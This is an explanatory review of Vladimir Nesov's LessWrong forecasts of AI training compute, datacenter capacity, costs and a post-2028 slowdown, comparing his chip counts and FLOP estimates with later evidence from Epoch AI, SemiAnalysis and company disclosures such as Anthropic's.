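# Vladimir Nesov's predictions about AI training compute, and how they have fared

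## How Nesov estimates training compute

Since 2023, Vladimir Nesov has been estimating how much computing power AI companies have, how much of it they use to train a model, and when the resulting models will come out. He publishes these estimates on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. They appear in comments, in a page of short notes called *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* that he began in October 2024, and in five longer posts: *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, *What o3 Becomes by 2028* (December 2024), *Slowdown After 2028* (May 2025), *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, and *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, which cites a May 2026 paper and so dates from the middle of that year.

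A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer's chips adjust those numbers until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means 2 × 10^25 operations. More training compute, used competently, tends to produce a more capable model. Companies mostly keep their figures private, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-4, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from things that are harder to hide, such as chip orders and a building's power supply.

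### One multiplication

The method is standard and fits on a line:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the maximum number of floating-point operations it can do each second. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

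*Slowdown After 2028* bases its GPT-4 estimate on about 24,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used in 2022. An A100 peaks at 0.3e15 FLOP/s, so the whole system peaks at 7.2e18. At 40% utilization, it does 2.9e18 useful operations per second and reaches Nesov's figure of 2e25 FLOP in about 80 days. The systems that companies started using in 2024 had around 100,000 H100s, the next generation of Nvidia chip, at 1e15 FLOP/s each. At 40% utilization, such a system does 4.2e26 FLOP in four months (10.5 million seconds), about twenty times GPT-4's total. A reader of the shortform, romeo, pointed out that one H100 at 40% utilization does about 1e21 FLOP a month.

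Nesov rounds freely. *Slowdown After 2028* gives "about 3e26" for the same 100,000 H100s, but the inputs in its footnote, 40% utilization and 3.5 months, multiply out to 3.7e26. His figures of 3e26 and 4e26 differ because of rounding and a different training duration, not because he changed his mind.

The GPT-4 estimate of 2e25 FLOP is less certain than its constant repetition suggests. In a footnote, Nesov puts the rumours and estimates at 20,000 to 25,000 A100s and credits the figure of 24,000 to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and datacenters. With 25,000 chips, 50% utilization and 90 days, the formula gives 2.9e25. With 10,000 chips and six months, it gives 2e25 again, so the total can be right even if the inputs are wrong. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, equates 1e29 FLOP with 5,000 times GPT-4, which also implies 2e25.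 An error of 50% would matter little by itself, but Nesov often expresses later models as multiples of GPT-4, so those figures would be off by the same proportion.

### Counting chips

Nesov often estimates the number of chips at a site from its power supply. One example is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. SemiAnalysis had estimated that 32 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips draw 24 to 27 kilowatts, and that seven buildings at the site draw 65 megawatts each. Those buildings could power about 600,000 chips, so Nesov inferred that the 400,000 then under discussion would probably fit in them without the next phase of construction. At 0.65e15 FLOP/s each, 400,000 Trainium 2s provide about as much compute as 250,000 H100s.

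The accuracy of the conversion depends on the assumed power draw per chip. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* assumes that a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, perhaps with another 10% for networking. One gigawatt of IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws) can then run 730,000 to 930,000 of the pieces of silicon Nvidia calls compute dies. The high end of that range is more than a quarter above the low end, and the range doesn't include uncertainty about how the dies are used.

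The ambiguity of the word "chip" is a worse problem. A Blackwell package contains two compute dies, and Nvidia mounts two packages on a board. People use "GB200" for the die, the package and the board, as *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* warns, so a count can be off by a factor of four. When Elon Musk spoke of "110K GB200s" for his company xAI, Nesov allowed that this might mean only 55,000 packages. The ambiguity has misled Nesov too. Early in 2025 Bloomberg reported 16,000 GB200s for the first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, and he thought this far too small for a serious training system. Then Crusoe, the site's developer, published a post with power figures, and he used them to revise the count to 100,000 packages or more. At about two kilowatts per package, a 100-megawatt building can hold about 50,000 packages, so Crusoe's figure of "50,000" makes sense only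 as a count of packages.

Nesov also changes units between posts. In 2025 he counts Blackwell packages, at 2.5e15 FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic, while in 2026 he counts dies, at 2.5e15 FLOP/s each in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures are correct, since a die is half a package and 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, but they are easy to confuse because the number is the same.

### Number formats

A chip can store numbers at different lengths. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and most chips do about twice as many FP8 operations per second. In 2024 Nesov already thought FP8 was practical for pretraining, with no loss of quality if the developer is careful. The same machine therefore has two possible compute totals, depending on which format is assumed. The table applies the assumptions from three of his posts to the same 100,000 H100s to show how much the estimate depends on them. The last column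 is the product of the ones before it.

| Post | Format | Peak FLOP/s per H100 | Utilization | Duration | Total for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | BF16 | 2e15 | 30% | 80 days | 4.1e26 |
| May 2025 | BF16 | 1e15 | 40% | 3.5 months | 3.7e26 |
| Mid-2026 | FP8 | 2e15 | 40% | 3 months | 6.3e26 |

The peak in the July 2024 row is a mistake. Nvidia's headline rating for the H100 assumes a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and ordinary training can't use it. The real BF16 peak is half as high. Nesov noticed at the time that SemiAnalysis had a figure two times lower than his and suspected that a footnote about this mode in the H100's specification might explain the gap. It did, and he corrected the number within the month. The total in that row still looks reasonable, but only because a low utilization and a short run happened to offset the doubled peak.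 (The post carries the label "Fermi estimates", meaning rough calculations that aim at the right power of ten, and by that standard it passes.)

The jump from May 2025 to 2026 comes almost entirely from Nesov's switch from BF16 to FP8, not from new hardware. He switched because Nvidia designed its next generation of chips, Rubin, around FP8. The usual rule of thumb for converting between the two formats doesn't hold for Rubin, whose FP8 speed is 4.4 times its BF16 speed, compared with twice for earlier chips.

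### Utilization and duration

Meta released one of the few hard figures on utilization in April 2025, when it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model. It said it was training the model in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and getting 390e12 FLOP/s from each. Nesov calculated that this is about 20% of an H100's FP8 peak, half the utilization Meta had reached with its older Llama 3 405B in BF16. Because the FP8 peak is twice the BF16 peak, this evidence suggests that Meta gained no throughput from using FP8.

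This casts doubt on the 2026 estimates, which assume 40% utilization in FP8. At Behemoth's 20%, they would all fall by half. Behemoth is harder to train efficiently because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, but the models in the 2026 post are too. A better defence of the 40% assumption is that Behemoth reflects only one company, Meta, which Nesov ranked below Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in competence at the time. Other developers may well achieve higher utilization, but they haven't published their figures.

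Training duration gets less attention, and Nesov has used values from 80 days to four months. Behemoth's total compute and training speed imply about a month and a half at full scale, and he adds some time at the start for a gradual ramp-up. So a plausible range for duration alone spans a factor of two.

### From what a system could train to what a company trained

All of these errors are modest compared with the one the last step can introduce. The formula gives the compute a model would get if the owner trained it on the whole system for months. The owner may not do that, and Behemoth shows how far the compute actually used can then differ from the estimate.

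Meta disclosed enough about Behemoth that its training compute can be calculated without a chip count. Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given piece of text) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and Meta trained it on at least 30 trillion tokens, which gives 5e25 FLOP. Nesov believed that Meta should by then have had well over 100,000 H100s. Training on 128,000 of them for three months, at the same poor 20% utilization, would have reached 4e26 FLOP. An estimate based on Meta's hardware would therefore have been eight times too high, even with the right chip count and utilization. Nesov thought Meta had in effect cancelled the model it meant to train on the large system.

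Companies also use their chips to serve existing models to customers and to run experiments. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* cites Epoch AI's estimate that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments instead of final training runs. A company's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model. The estimate doesn't directly refute Nesov, because a company can train one model on its biggest system for three months and still use most of the year's compute elsewhere.

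In the 2026 post, Nesov guesses what share of a company's power goes to pretraining. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that each leading company had one to two gigawatts at the end of 2025 and allots 300 megawatts of that to pretraining. It allots one gigawatt out of three or four for 2027 models, and three out of ten for 2028 models. These shares are the least supported inputs in the calculation. The compute totals are proportional to them, so if a company gave pretraining 100 megawatts instead of 300, with the same chips and duration, its model would get a third of the compute.

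### What counts as a hit or a miss

Claims about hardware, training runs and releases need different evidence, even when Nesov makes all three in one sentence. Construction records and power connections can show whether a site holds 400,000 chips, but not whether xAI's Grok 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3e26 FLOP, an estimate Nesov prefaces with "possibly". Confirming that figure requires a statement from the developer, or the model's parameter and token counts. Release dates are public, but companies choose names and dates for their own reasons, and a model that arrives on schedule may have used far less compute than estimated.

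Many of the claims are also conditional. Early in 2025 Nesov wrote that GPT-5 should appear in late 2025 at the earliest, if OpenAI kept to a pattern of using about 100 times more raw compute for each whole version number. An earlier, smaller GPT-5 would break the condition but leave his arithmetic about chips intact. Readers objected to the condition at the time. One doubted that OpenAI had any such convention. Another, Thane Ruthenis, cited a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to argue that GPT-5 would be a wrapper around existing models. Nesov answered that the pattern was a further clue that let him make a more concrete point estimate. He was therefore betting, at least a little, that the pattern would continue, and that part of the forecast can be scored as wrong if it did not.

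Nesov has also defended his approach more generally, writing in a discussion of self-improving AI systems that it is "useful to frame most ideas as exploratory engineering rather than forecasting". Exploratory engineering is the study of what someone could build, whether or not anyone will. Much of his work on compute fits this description. For example, his claim that a site is "enough to pretrain models for about 4e27" can be true even if the owner never trains such a model. But the description doesn't fit his statements about what a company will build by a given year, or those that attach a capacity figure to a product. The 2026 post derives 1.3e27 from a 300-megawatt system and then adds that this is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, which is a factual claim about a particular training run.

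Agreement with other estimators is weak evidence for Nesov's estimates, because he builds on their numbers. SemiAnalysis supplied the count of 24,000 A100s for GPT-4 and the power draw of Trainium 2, and its head, Dylan Patel, is a source for Nesov's figure of 100,000 H100s in Microsoft's buildings near Phoenix. The 2026 post also uses a SemiAnalysis estimate for the growth in total compute from 2028 to 2030. Nesov takes the trend in compute per dollar from Epoch AI, but he compared it with his own datacenter costs, which gave growth of 1.42 times per year against Epoch AI's 1.39. Meta's figures for Behemoth are stronger evidence than agreement with these estimators, because Meta ran the chips itself.

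## Cluster sizes, datacenter dates and cost

Nesov's claims about hardware are the easiest to check because datacenter construction is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of the largest sites in H100-equivalents, meaning a site's peak 8-bit FLOP/s divided by that of one H100. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.3 for sites that have held the size record, and within a factor of 1.5 for the others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks each building at one Texas site up to November 2026.

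Nesov made the claims below in December 2024, except for the one about Abilene, which dates from spring 2025.

| Date | Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | xAI has 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024 | Held |
| Dec 2024 | Microsoft has 100,000 H100s in Goodyear, Arizona, in 2024 | 58,000 in January 2025, 210,000 by September 2025 | Probably some months early |
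| Dec 2024 | Meta has 100,000 H100s for Llama 4 in 2024 | Epoch AI lists no Meta site that early | Unsettled |
| Dec 2024 | Amazon's 400,000 Trainium 2s (250,000 H100-equivalents) become useful in 2025 | 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 470,000 in December | Held |
| Dec 2024 | Google has two groups of nearby sites with about 1 GW each by the end of 2025 | About 440,000 and 240,000 H100-equivalents | Probably too high |
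| Spring 2025 | Abilene has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 | About 400,000 by November 2026 | Held, at the low end |
| Dec 2024 | 5 GW training systems costing $100-200bn are ready by 2028, maybe late 2027 | Largest site projected for January 2028 is about 2 GW | Unlikely at one site, open across several |

Nesov and SemiAnalysis give a higher figure for Goodyear than Epoch AI, which estimates 58,000 H100s. Even 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate is 87,000, which is still below their figure. Nesov later estimated that one building at the site holds 32,000 H100s, so 58,000 would fit two working buildings out of the three he counted. The site grew quickly in 2025, and the disagreement is probably about when the third building came online.

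Meta's absence from Epoch AI's list proves little, since the list covers about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

Google is harder to assess because Epoch AI's list gives the compute but not the power of these two groups of sites, one in Ohio and the other across Iowa and Nebraska. If Google's chips need as much power per unit of compute as Nesov's H100 systems (150 MW for 100,000 chips), the Ohio group had roughly 650 MW at the end of 2025 and the Iowa and Nebraska group roughly 360 MW. The Ohio chips would have to use about 50% more power per unit of compute than that for the group to reach a gigawatt. That is possible, and Epoch AI may also have missed some buildings.

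### Abilene and the Bloomberg report

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's datacenter programme. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that it would have 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Nesov thought this far too few because 64,000 of these Blackwell chips would equal only 160,000 H100s, and xAI already had 200,000 in Memphis. The first 16,000 would cost only about $1bn, and OpenAI had much more to spend. He concluded that OpenAI would have to train on Microsoft's machines in 2025, and he suspected that Nvidia was having trouble producing Blackwells.

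The phrase Bloomberg used, which OODA Loop's *Stargate to Require 64,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2026* preserves, was "GB200 semiconductors". A reader told Nesov that "GB200" normally means a "superchip", which has two Blackwell chips and an ordinary processor. Nvidia also sells boards with four chips and systems with eight. Here is how the count changes, with "chip" meaning a package:

| Meaning of one "GB200" | First phase | End of 2026 |
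|---|---|---|
| One chip | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Two chips | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Four chips | 64,000 | 256,000 |
| Eight chips | 128,000 | 512,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of what Oracle installed | 50,000 (September 2025) | 400,000 (November 2026) |

Nesov settled on eight within weeks, after Crusoe published its power figures. Crusoe planned two buildings first and six more in 2026, a fourfold increase that matched the ratio of Bloomberg's two numbers, so he kept the ratio but discarded the unit. He admitted that the unit made little sense, because Abilene uses racks of 72 chips, and guessed that someone had made a mistake.

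Nesov was right that the site would be several times larger than the report suggested. His explanation is less certain, because 400,000 chips would mean 6.25 chips per "GB200", and no Nvidia product has 6.25 chips. The reader who took a GB200 to be a superchip had also suggested that Bloomberg might be counting only Oracle's share of the chips. That explanation doesn't fit either, because Oracle owns all the chips at Abilene.

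Abilene's chips came online a little later than Nesov predicted. He expected 100,000 to 128,000 of them by summer 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the first building, with about 50,000, was fully running in late September and the second in late December. Two more followed in May 2026. On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Those six hold about 300,000 chips. The last two, with another 100,000, are probably running as well. Epoch AI estimates that they started around November 1, which would bring the site to 824 MW and just over a million H100-equivalents. That date is inferred from satellite images, in which the eighth building looked about as finished in March as the third had looked seven months before it opened.

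Nesov's power estimate was good. In March 2025 he calculated 800 to 920 MW for the eight buildings, when Crusoe was advertising 1.2 GW.

His cost estimates are harder to check. *Slowdown After 2028* prices Abilene at $22-28bn, from about $4 million per rack, and calls this "all-in". Nesov later learned that Crusoe's share of the project, covering the buildings, power and cooling, was worth $15bn, and he raised the total to $40-45bn. Epoch AI estimates $31.2bn. A SemiAnalysis figure that Nesov cites, about $50bn per gigawatt including buildings, would put Abilene at $41bn. The estimators disagree by about a third, and nobody involved in the project has published its full cost.

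### One training run across several sites

A training system can in principle span several sites, which is why Nesov added Google's nearby campuses together. In December 2024 he argued that a network carrying about 300 terabits per second between sites might be enough for a 1 GW system. He based the estimate on Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each training step took about six seconds, after which the chips had to share about 1.6 terabytes of gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters).

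A system of 500,000 Blackwells has 80 times the compute. Under the usual scaling rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so the model would be nine times larger, with about 15 terabytes of gradients. Because fast links join 72 Blackwells in a rack, compared with eight H100s in a server, the step would shorten to about 2.4 seconds. Sending the gradients in 0.4 seconds, a small part of the step, would require 300 terabits per second.

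In 2025 he repeated the calculation for a 2 GW system in 2028 and got 240 terabits per second, or up to 2,000 if the sites exchange gradients at higher precision. Even then, the exchange would take as long as the computation, so the chips would be idle half the time unless the developer processed more text per step. One pair of optical fibres carries 30 to 70 terabits per second, and an overland cable holds hundreds of pairs. The difficulty is connecting new sites with enough fibre at short notice.

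The arithmetic shows that such training is feasible, but companies have done little of it at the largest scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI said that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below the frontier. Nesov had thought Microsoft might link 500,000 to 700,000 Blackwells, 300,000 of them at one site. Microsoft's Atlanta site was on course for about 300,000 Blackwells' worth of compute in June 2026, but that doesn't show whether Microsoft trains one model across Atlanta and other sites.

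### Growth from 2022 to 2026

Nesov calculates that the largest training systems grew by a factor of 3.55 a year from 2022 to 2026. GPT-4's system had 7.2e18 FLOP/s, and the one at Abilene has 1.1e21, about 160 times as much. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year.

The figures agree even more closely over the period they both cover. Nesov's figures give 11-fold growth in two years, from 100,000 H100s in 2024 to Abilene in 2026, which is also 3.3 times a year. His four-year figure is higher because it includes the earlier jump from A100s to H100s. That figure also assumes about 450,000 chips at Abilene, and with 400,000 it falls to 3.4 times a year.

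Some of this is luck. Epoch AI fitted its trend to only ten observations, several from the same sites. When it varied the data to reflect their uncertainty, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The two estimates also share a data point, xAI's 100,000 H100s. Still, Nesov had his figure by May 2025, when most of Epoch AI's ten records were still to come.

### How much compute each company has

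A company's total datacenter capacity is much larger than the capacity of its biggest training system. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted a 10 GW OpenAI cluster for 2027 or 2028, Nesov replied that the 10 GW was the total across many datacenters, most of which would serve users or run smaller experiments. Wildeford withdrew the prediction.

In mid-2026, Nesov estimated that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW of compute at the end of 2025, and would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 10 GW at the end of 2027. These figures cover only compute that the company controls, including what it rents. They leave out the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this cloud resale adds around 25% to each company's total, and possibly as much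 as 50% to OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both within the 2025 range. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Anthropic had 1.4 GW, though this number comes from a memo by OpenAI, its competitor.

A reader objected to Nesov's prediction for 2026 because Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected both companies to reach 5 or 6 GW. Nesov answered that Patel was including cloud resale, and that Patel had put Anthropic's own capacity at just over 2 GW in the same interview. Patel also said in the interview that Anthropic needed well above 5 GW by the end of the year and would find it very hard to get. If resale adds 25% to a company's own capacity, a total of 5 or 6 GW includes 4 to 4.8 GW of its own, a little above Nesov's range.

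Spending is another way to test the predictions, using Nesov's rule of thumb that a gigawatt costs about $12bn a year to use. OpenAI reportedly spent $16bn on cloud compute in 2025, which would pay for an average of 1.3 GW. Its disclosed capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 GW that year, so the rule fits well. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50bn, according to Epoch AI. That would pay for an average of 4.2 GW, and the year-end figure should be higher because capacity was growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, enough for about 3.3 GW. So 3 to 4 GW looks right for Anthropic and too low for OpenAI, though Nesov had allowed that OpenAI might plausibly exceed 4 GW.

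Nesov's figure of 10 GW for 2027 is close to OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports that OpenAI expects Anthropic to have only seven or eight by then. OpenAI gave that estimate while making a case to its investors, and Anthropic has kept signing contracts, including one with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). Patel's agreement on the 10 GW isn't independent support, because Nesov took the figure from him.

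Nesov projects that a leading company will have 40 GW in 2030. OpenAI's own target is lower, at 30 GW by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which adds that the company had identified just over 8 GW of that.

### The 5 GW system

Nesov changed his mind most about the next step after Abilene. In December 2024, just after OpenAI announced strong results from its reasoning model o3, he began a post by saying that $150bn training systems "will be built in 2026-2027". Later in the post he was more cautious. He expected 5 GW systems to be ready for training by 2028, maybe late 2027, and wrote that $100-200bn seemed too much for a company to allocate without a stronger case, which he hoped o3's successors would provide.

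By May 2025 Nesov considered a $140bn system in 2028 only "borderline plausible". In the comments on his post from that month, he wrote that 2 GW in 2028 was more likely, with 5 GW arriving in 2029-2031, because companies weren't talking about 5 GW sites enough for him to be sure of them. Later that year OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate sites totalling about 7 GW over three years. Nesov took this as evidence against a 5 GW training system by the end of 2028, since the plan split the power among several sites.

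Current construction supports the 2 GW figure. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 15 million for Nesov's $140bn system. OpenAI's biggest known project, in Shackelford County near Abilene, should reach 2 GW and 4.2 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. That would be a fourfold increase over Abilene's compute in two years, compared with an eleven- or twelvefold increase on the old trend. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW.

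Money is less of an obstacle than Nesov expected. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a typical AI datacenter costs $29bn per gigawatt of total facility power, so 5 GW would cost about $145bn, in the middle of his original range. At $12bn per gigawatt-year, using 5 GW would cost $60bn a year, only a fifth more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, made $517bn in compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information. The companies can pay for 5 GW, but they are spreading it over many sites and using much of it to serve customers.

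Nesov's mid-2026 estimates account for this. He expects a 2028 model to use 3 GW and a 2029 model to use 5 GW. That power comes out of the company's total and need not all be at one site. The 5 GW system would then arrive within about a year of his first date, but only if companies learn to train across sites or build larger sites than they have announced.

### The slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* extends the trend in the cost of AI training systems to 2030. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4-5bn in 2024, and Abilene's hardware cost about five and a half times as much two years later, which is growth of 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140bn in 2028 and $770bn in 2030. Nesov thought nobody would pay $770bn unless AI had become far more capable and profitable by then.

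If spending then stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. After six years of growth, the $140bn system would have about 2,000 times the FLOP/s of GPT-4's system. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until around 2050. Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower because 3.7 years of growth at the new rate equal one year at the old rate.

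Several commenters thought Nesov had overlooked the possibility of chips getting cheaper. Nvidia charges far more for them than they cost to make, and competition could bring the price down. Nesov replied that even if 90% of an H100 server's price were profit, removing that profit would cut the cost of a whole system by about 62%. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, that saves 2.8 years out of 22. If prices fall before 2029, the saving would speed up the period of fast growth and increase its contrast with the 2030s.

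One commenter rebuilt the forecast from the supply side, multiplying improvements in chips by growth in chip production and by the share of chips that go into one training run. This gave growth of about 3.4 times a year for the near future, close to Nesov's figure, but 1.56 times a year after the slowdown, compared with Nesov's 1.4, because factories would keep expanding. Nesov didn't think world chip production was a good guide to what one company could afford, so he used a historical comparison instead. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19-26bn in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies were spending three or four times that every year. Similar growth after an AI slump would allow an $840bn system by 2050 and bring the second factor of 2,000 forward to about 2045. The two then agreed on roughly 1.55 times a year, though Nesov expected less steady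 growth, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" before spending recovered.

This concession moves the headline date five years earlier, but it still leaves a slowdown of about three times, down from 3.7.

By contrast, another objection is that chips may improve more slowly if spending on them levels off, because chip designers pay for research out of sales. Nesov accepted that this would make the slowdown worse. He treats 1.4 times a year as a long-running trend to adjust from, and doesn't claim to know what will sustain it.

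Another commenter argued that people would notice the slowdown late, because developers take time to learn to use new hardware well. If compute growth slows in 2029, AI progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032. Nesov has similarly written that a slowdown in training systems after 2026 might not show up in available models until 2028-2029.

Epoch AI reached a related conclusion with a different argument in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15-20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and were growing faster than the industry. Patel later said that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for these two companies. Once they use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in new capacity at about 2.5 times a year. To keep the leading companies' compute growing fourfold a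 year after that point, total spending on AI chips and datacenters, already approaching $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Unlike Nesov's argument, this one doesn't depend on the price of a single training system, so it still applies if companies spread their chips over many sites.

Both forecasts depend on revenue, and a commenter urged Nesov to forecast it directly, since companies decide what to build next partly from what they earned on the last round. Nesov used the existing technology giants as a guide and estimated that an AI mildly useful to everyone might bring its owner about $100bn a year, enough for a 5 GW system every two years but not for a $770bn one. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9bn to $30bn in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45bn by May.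 If revenue at the leading companies grows well past $100bn a year without slowing, spending may not level off when he expected.

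## How much compute went into the models

Nesov has been more accurate about how much hardware companies have than about how much of it they use to train a model. In December 2024 he estimated that the models then in use had been trained with 4e25 to 1e26 FLOP, because before 2024 nobody had a training system much larger than 30,000 H100s. By December, systems with 100,000 H100s had existed for at least six months. He expected models trained with 2e26 to 6e26 FLOP to appear "imminently" and to be "ubiquitous in 2025".

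### The models of 2025

The best candidates are GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that each used about 3e26 FLOP in BF16, or twice that if the developers used FP8. Epoch AI's hardware estimates support this better for Grok 3 than for GPT-4.5. xAI had 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024, early enough to train for about the three and a half months Nesov assumed before the end of the year. But Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Goodyear site, which Nesov thought OpenAI was using, had 58,000 H100s, enough for only 2.1e26 FLOP in the same time. OpenAI may have used other sites too, and neither developer has confirmed a total.

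Elsewhere the forecast did badly. The most compute Meta used was about 5e25 FLOP, for Behemoth. Nesov had made a separate, bolder prediction about Anthropic in late 2024. He thought Amazon's Trainium 2 system would let the company train its mid to late 2025 models with 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP, more than most rivals could manage.

Contrary evidence appeared within months. In March, the programmer Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had said Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. At $2 per H100-hour, the price Nesov used, $30-50 million buys 2e25 to 4e25 FLOP. However, Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, so an Opus model could still be much larger.

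### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) He and another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, in many cases much less. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure by 机器之心.

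They chose 1e26 because California and New York use it as a threshold in their AI safety laws. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish was arguing that this threshold misses capable models and that 1e25 would be better. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He doesn't have the other companies' figures, though, so the disclosure is only weak evidence about GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

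Anthropic's statement also gave no total for any single model, and because its list includes small models, "most" of the list could leave out all the largest ones. Nesov made this point the next day in reply to a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), who had taken the statement in *backslashN's Shortform* to cover Anthropic's frontier models in general. Nesov wrote that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, could have used more than 1e26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did. But he accepted that some Opus models must be below 1e26, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

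Opus 5.5 is harder to reconcile with Nesov's view than he acknowledged. It scored 177.4 on Anthropic's internal capability index in September, higher than the 174.6 that Fable 5.1, from the larger Fable line, scored in August. That makes Opus 5.5 an obvious candidate for a model that advanced the frontier with less than 1e26 FLOP of training compute. If it did, Anthropic's training methods have improved more than Nesov assumes.

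### Nesov's revision

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained Opus 4.x, which includes versions 4.5 to 4.8, with 3e26 FLOP in FP8. In his reply, he replaced nearly every number behind that guess. The table shows the compute calculated in two ways, from the chips (three months at 40% utilization) and from the model.

| | Old guess | New guess |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
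| Compute, from the chips | 3.2e26 | 7.9e25 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute, from 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 |

The two methods agree to within 10% for both guesses, so each is at least consistent with itself.

The total falls by a factor of four because switching to BF16 and halving the number of chips each cut it in half. Changing the format alone would have left Opus at 1.6e26, still above Anthropic's ceiling, so Nesov also had to assume fewer chips.

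Nesov's figure of 50,000 H100s was closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. In late 2024 Anthropic said that the new Amazon system would have more than five times the computing power it had used to train its current models. Nesov counted that system as 250,000 H100s and divided by five. But "more than five times" could also mean ten times, which would give 25,000.

Nesov calculated that 50,000 H100s for four months would cost $300 million, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a figure of around $100 million in June 2024. Nesov explained the difference by supposing that Amodei's figure was for Sonnet and that Opus cost more. At the same price per hour, the compute in his new guess for Opus would cost about $110 million, which is close to Amodei's figure.

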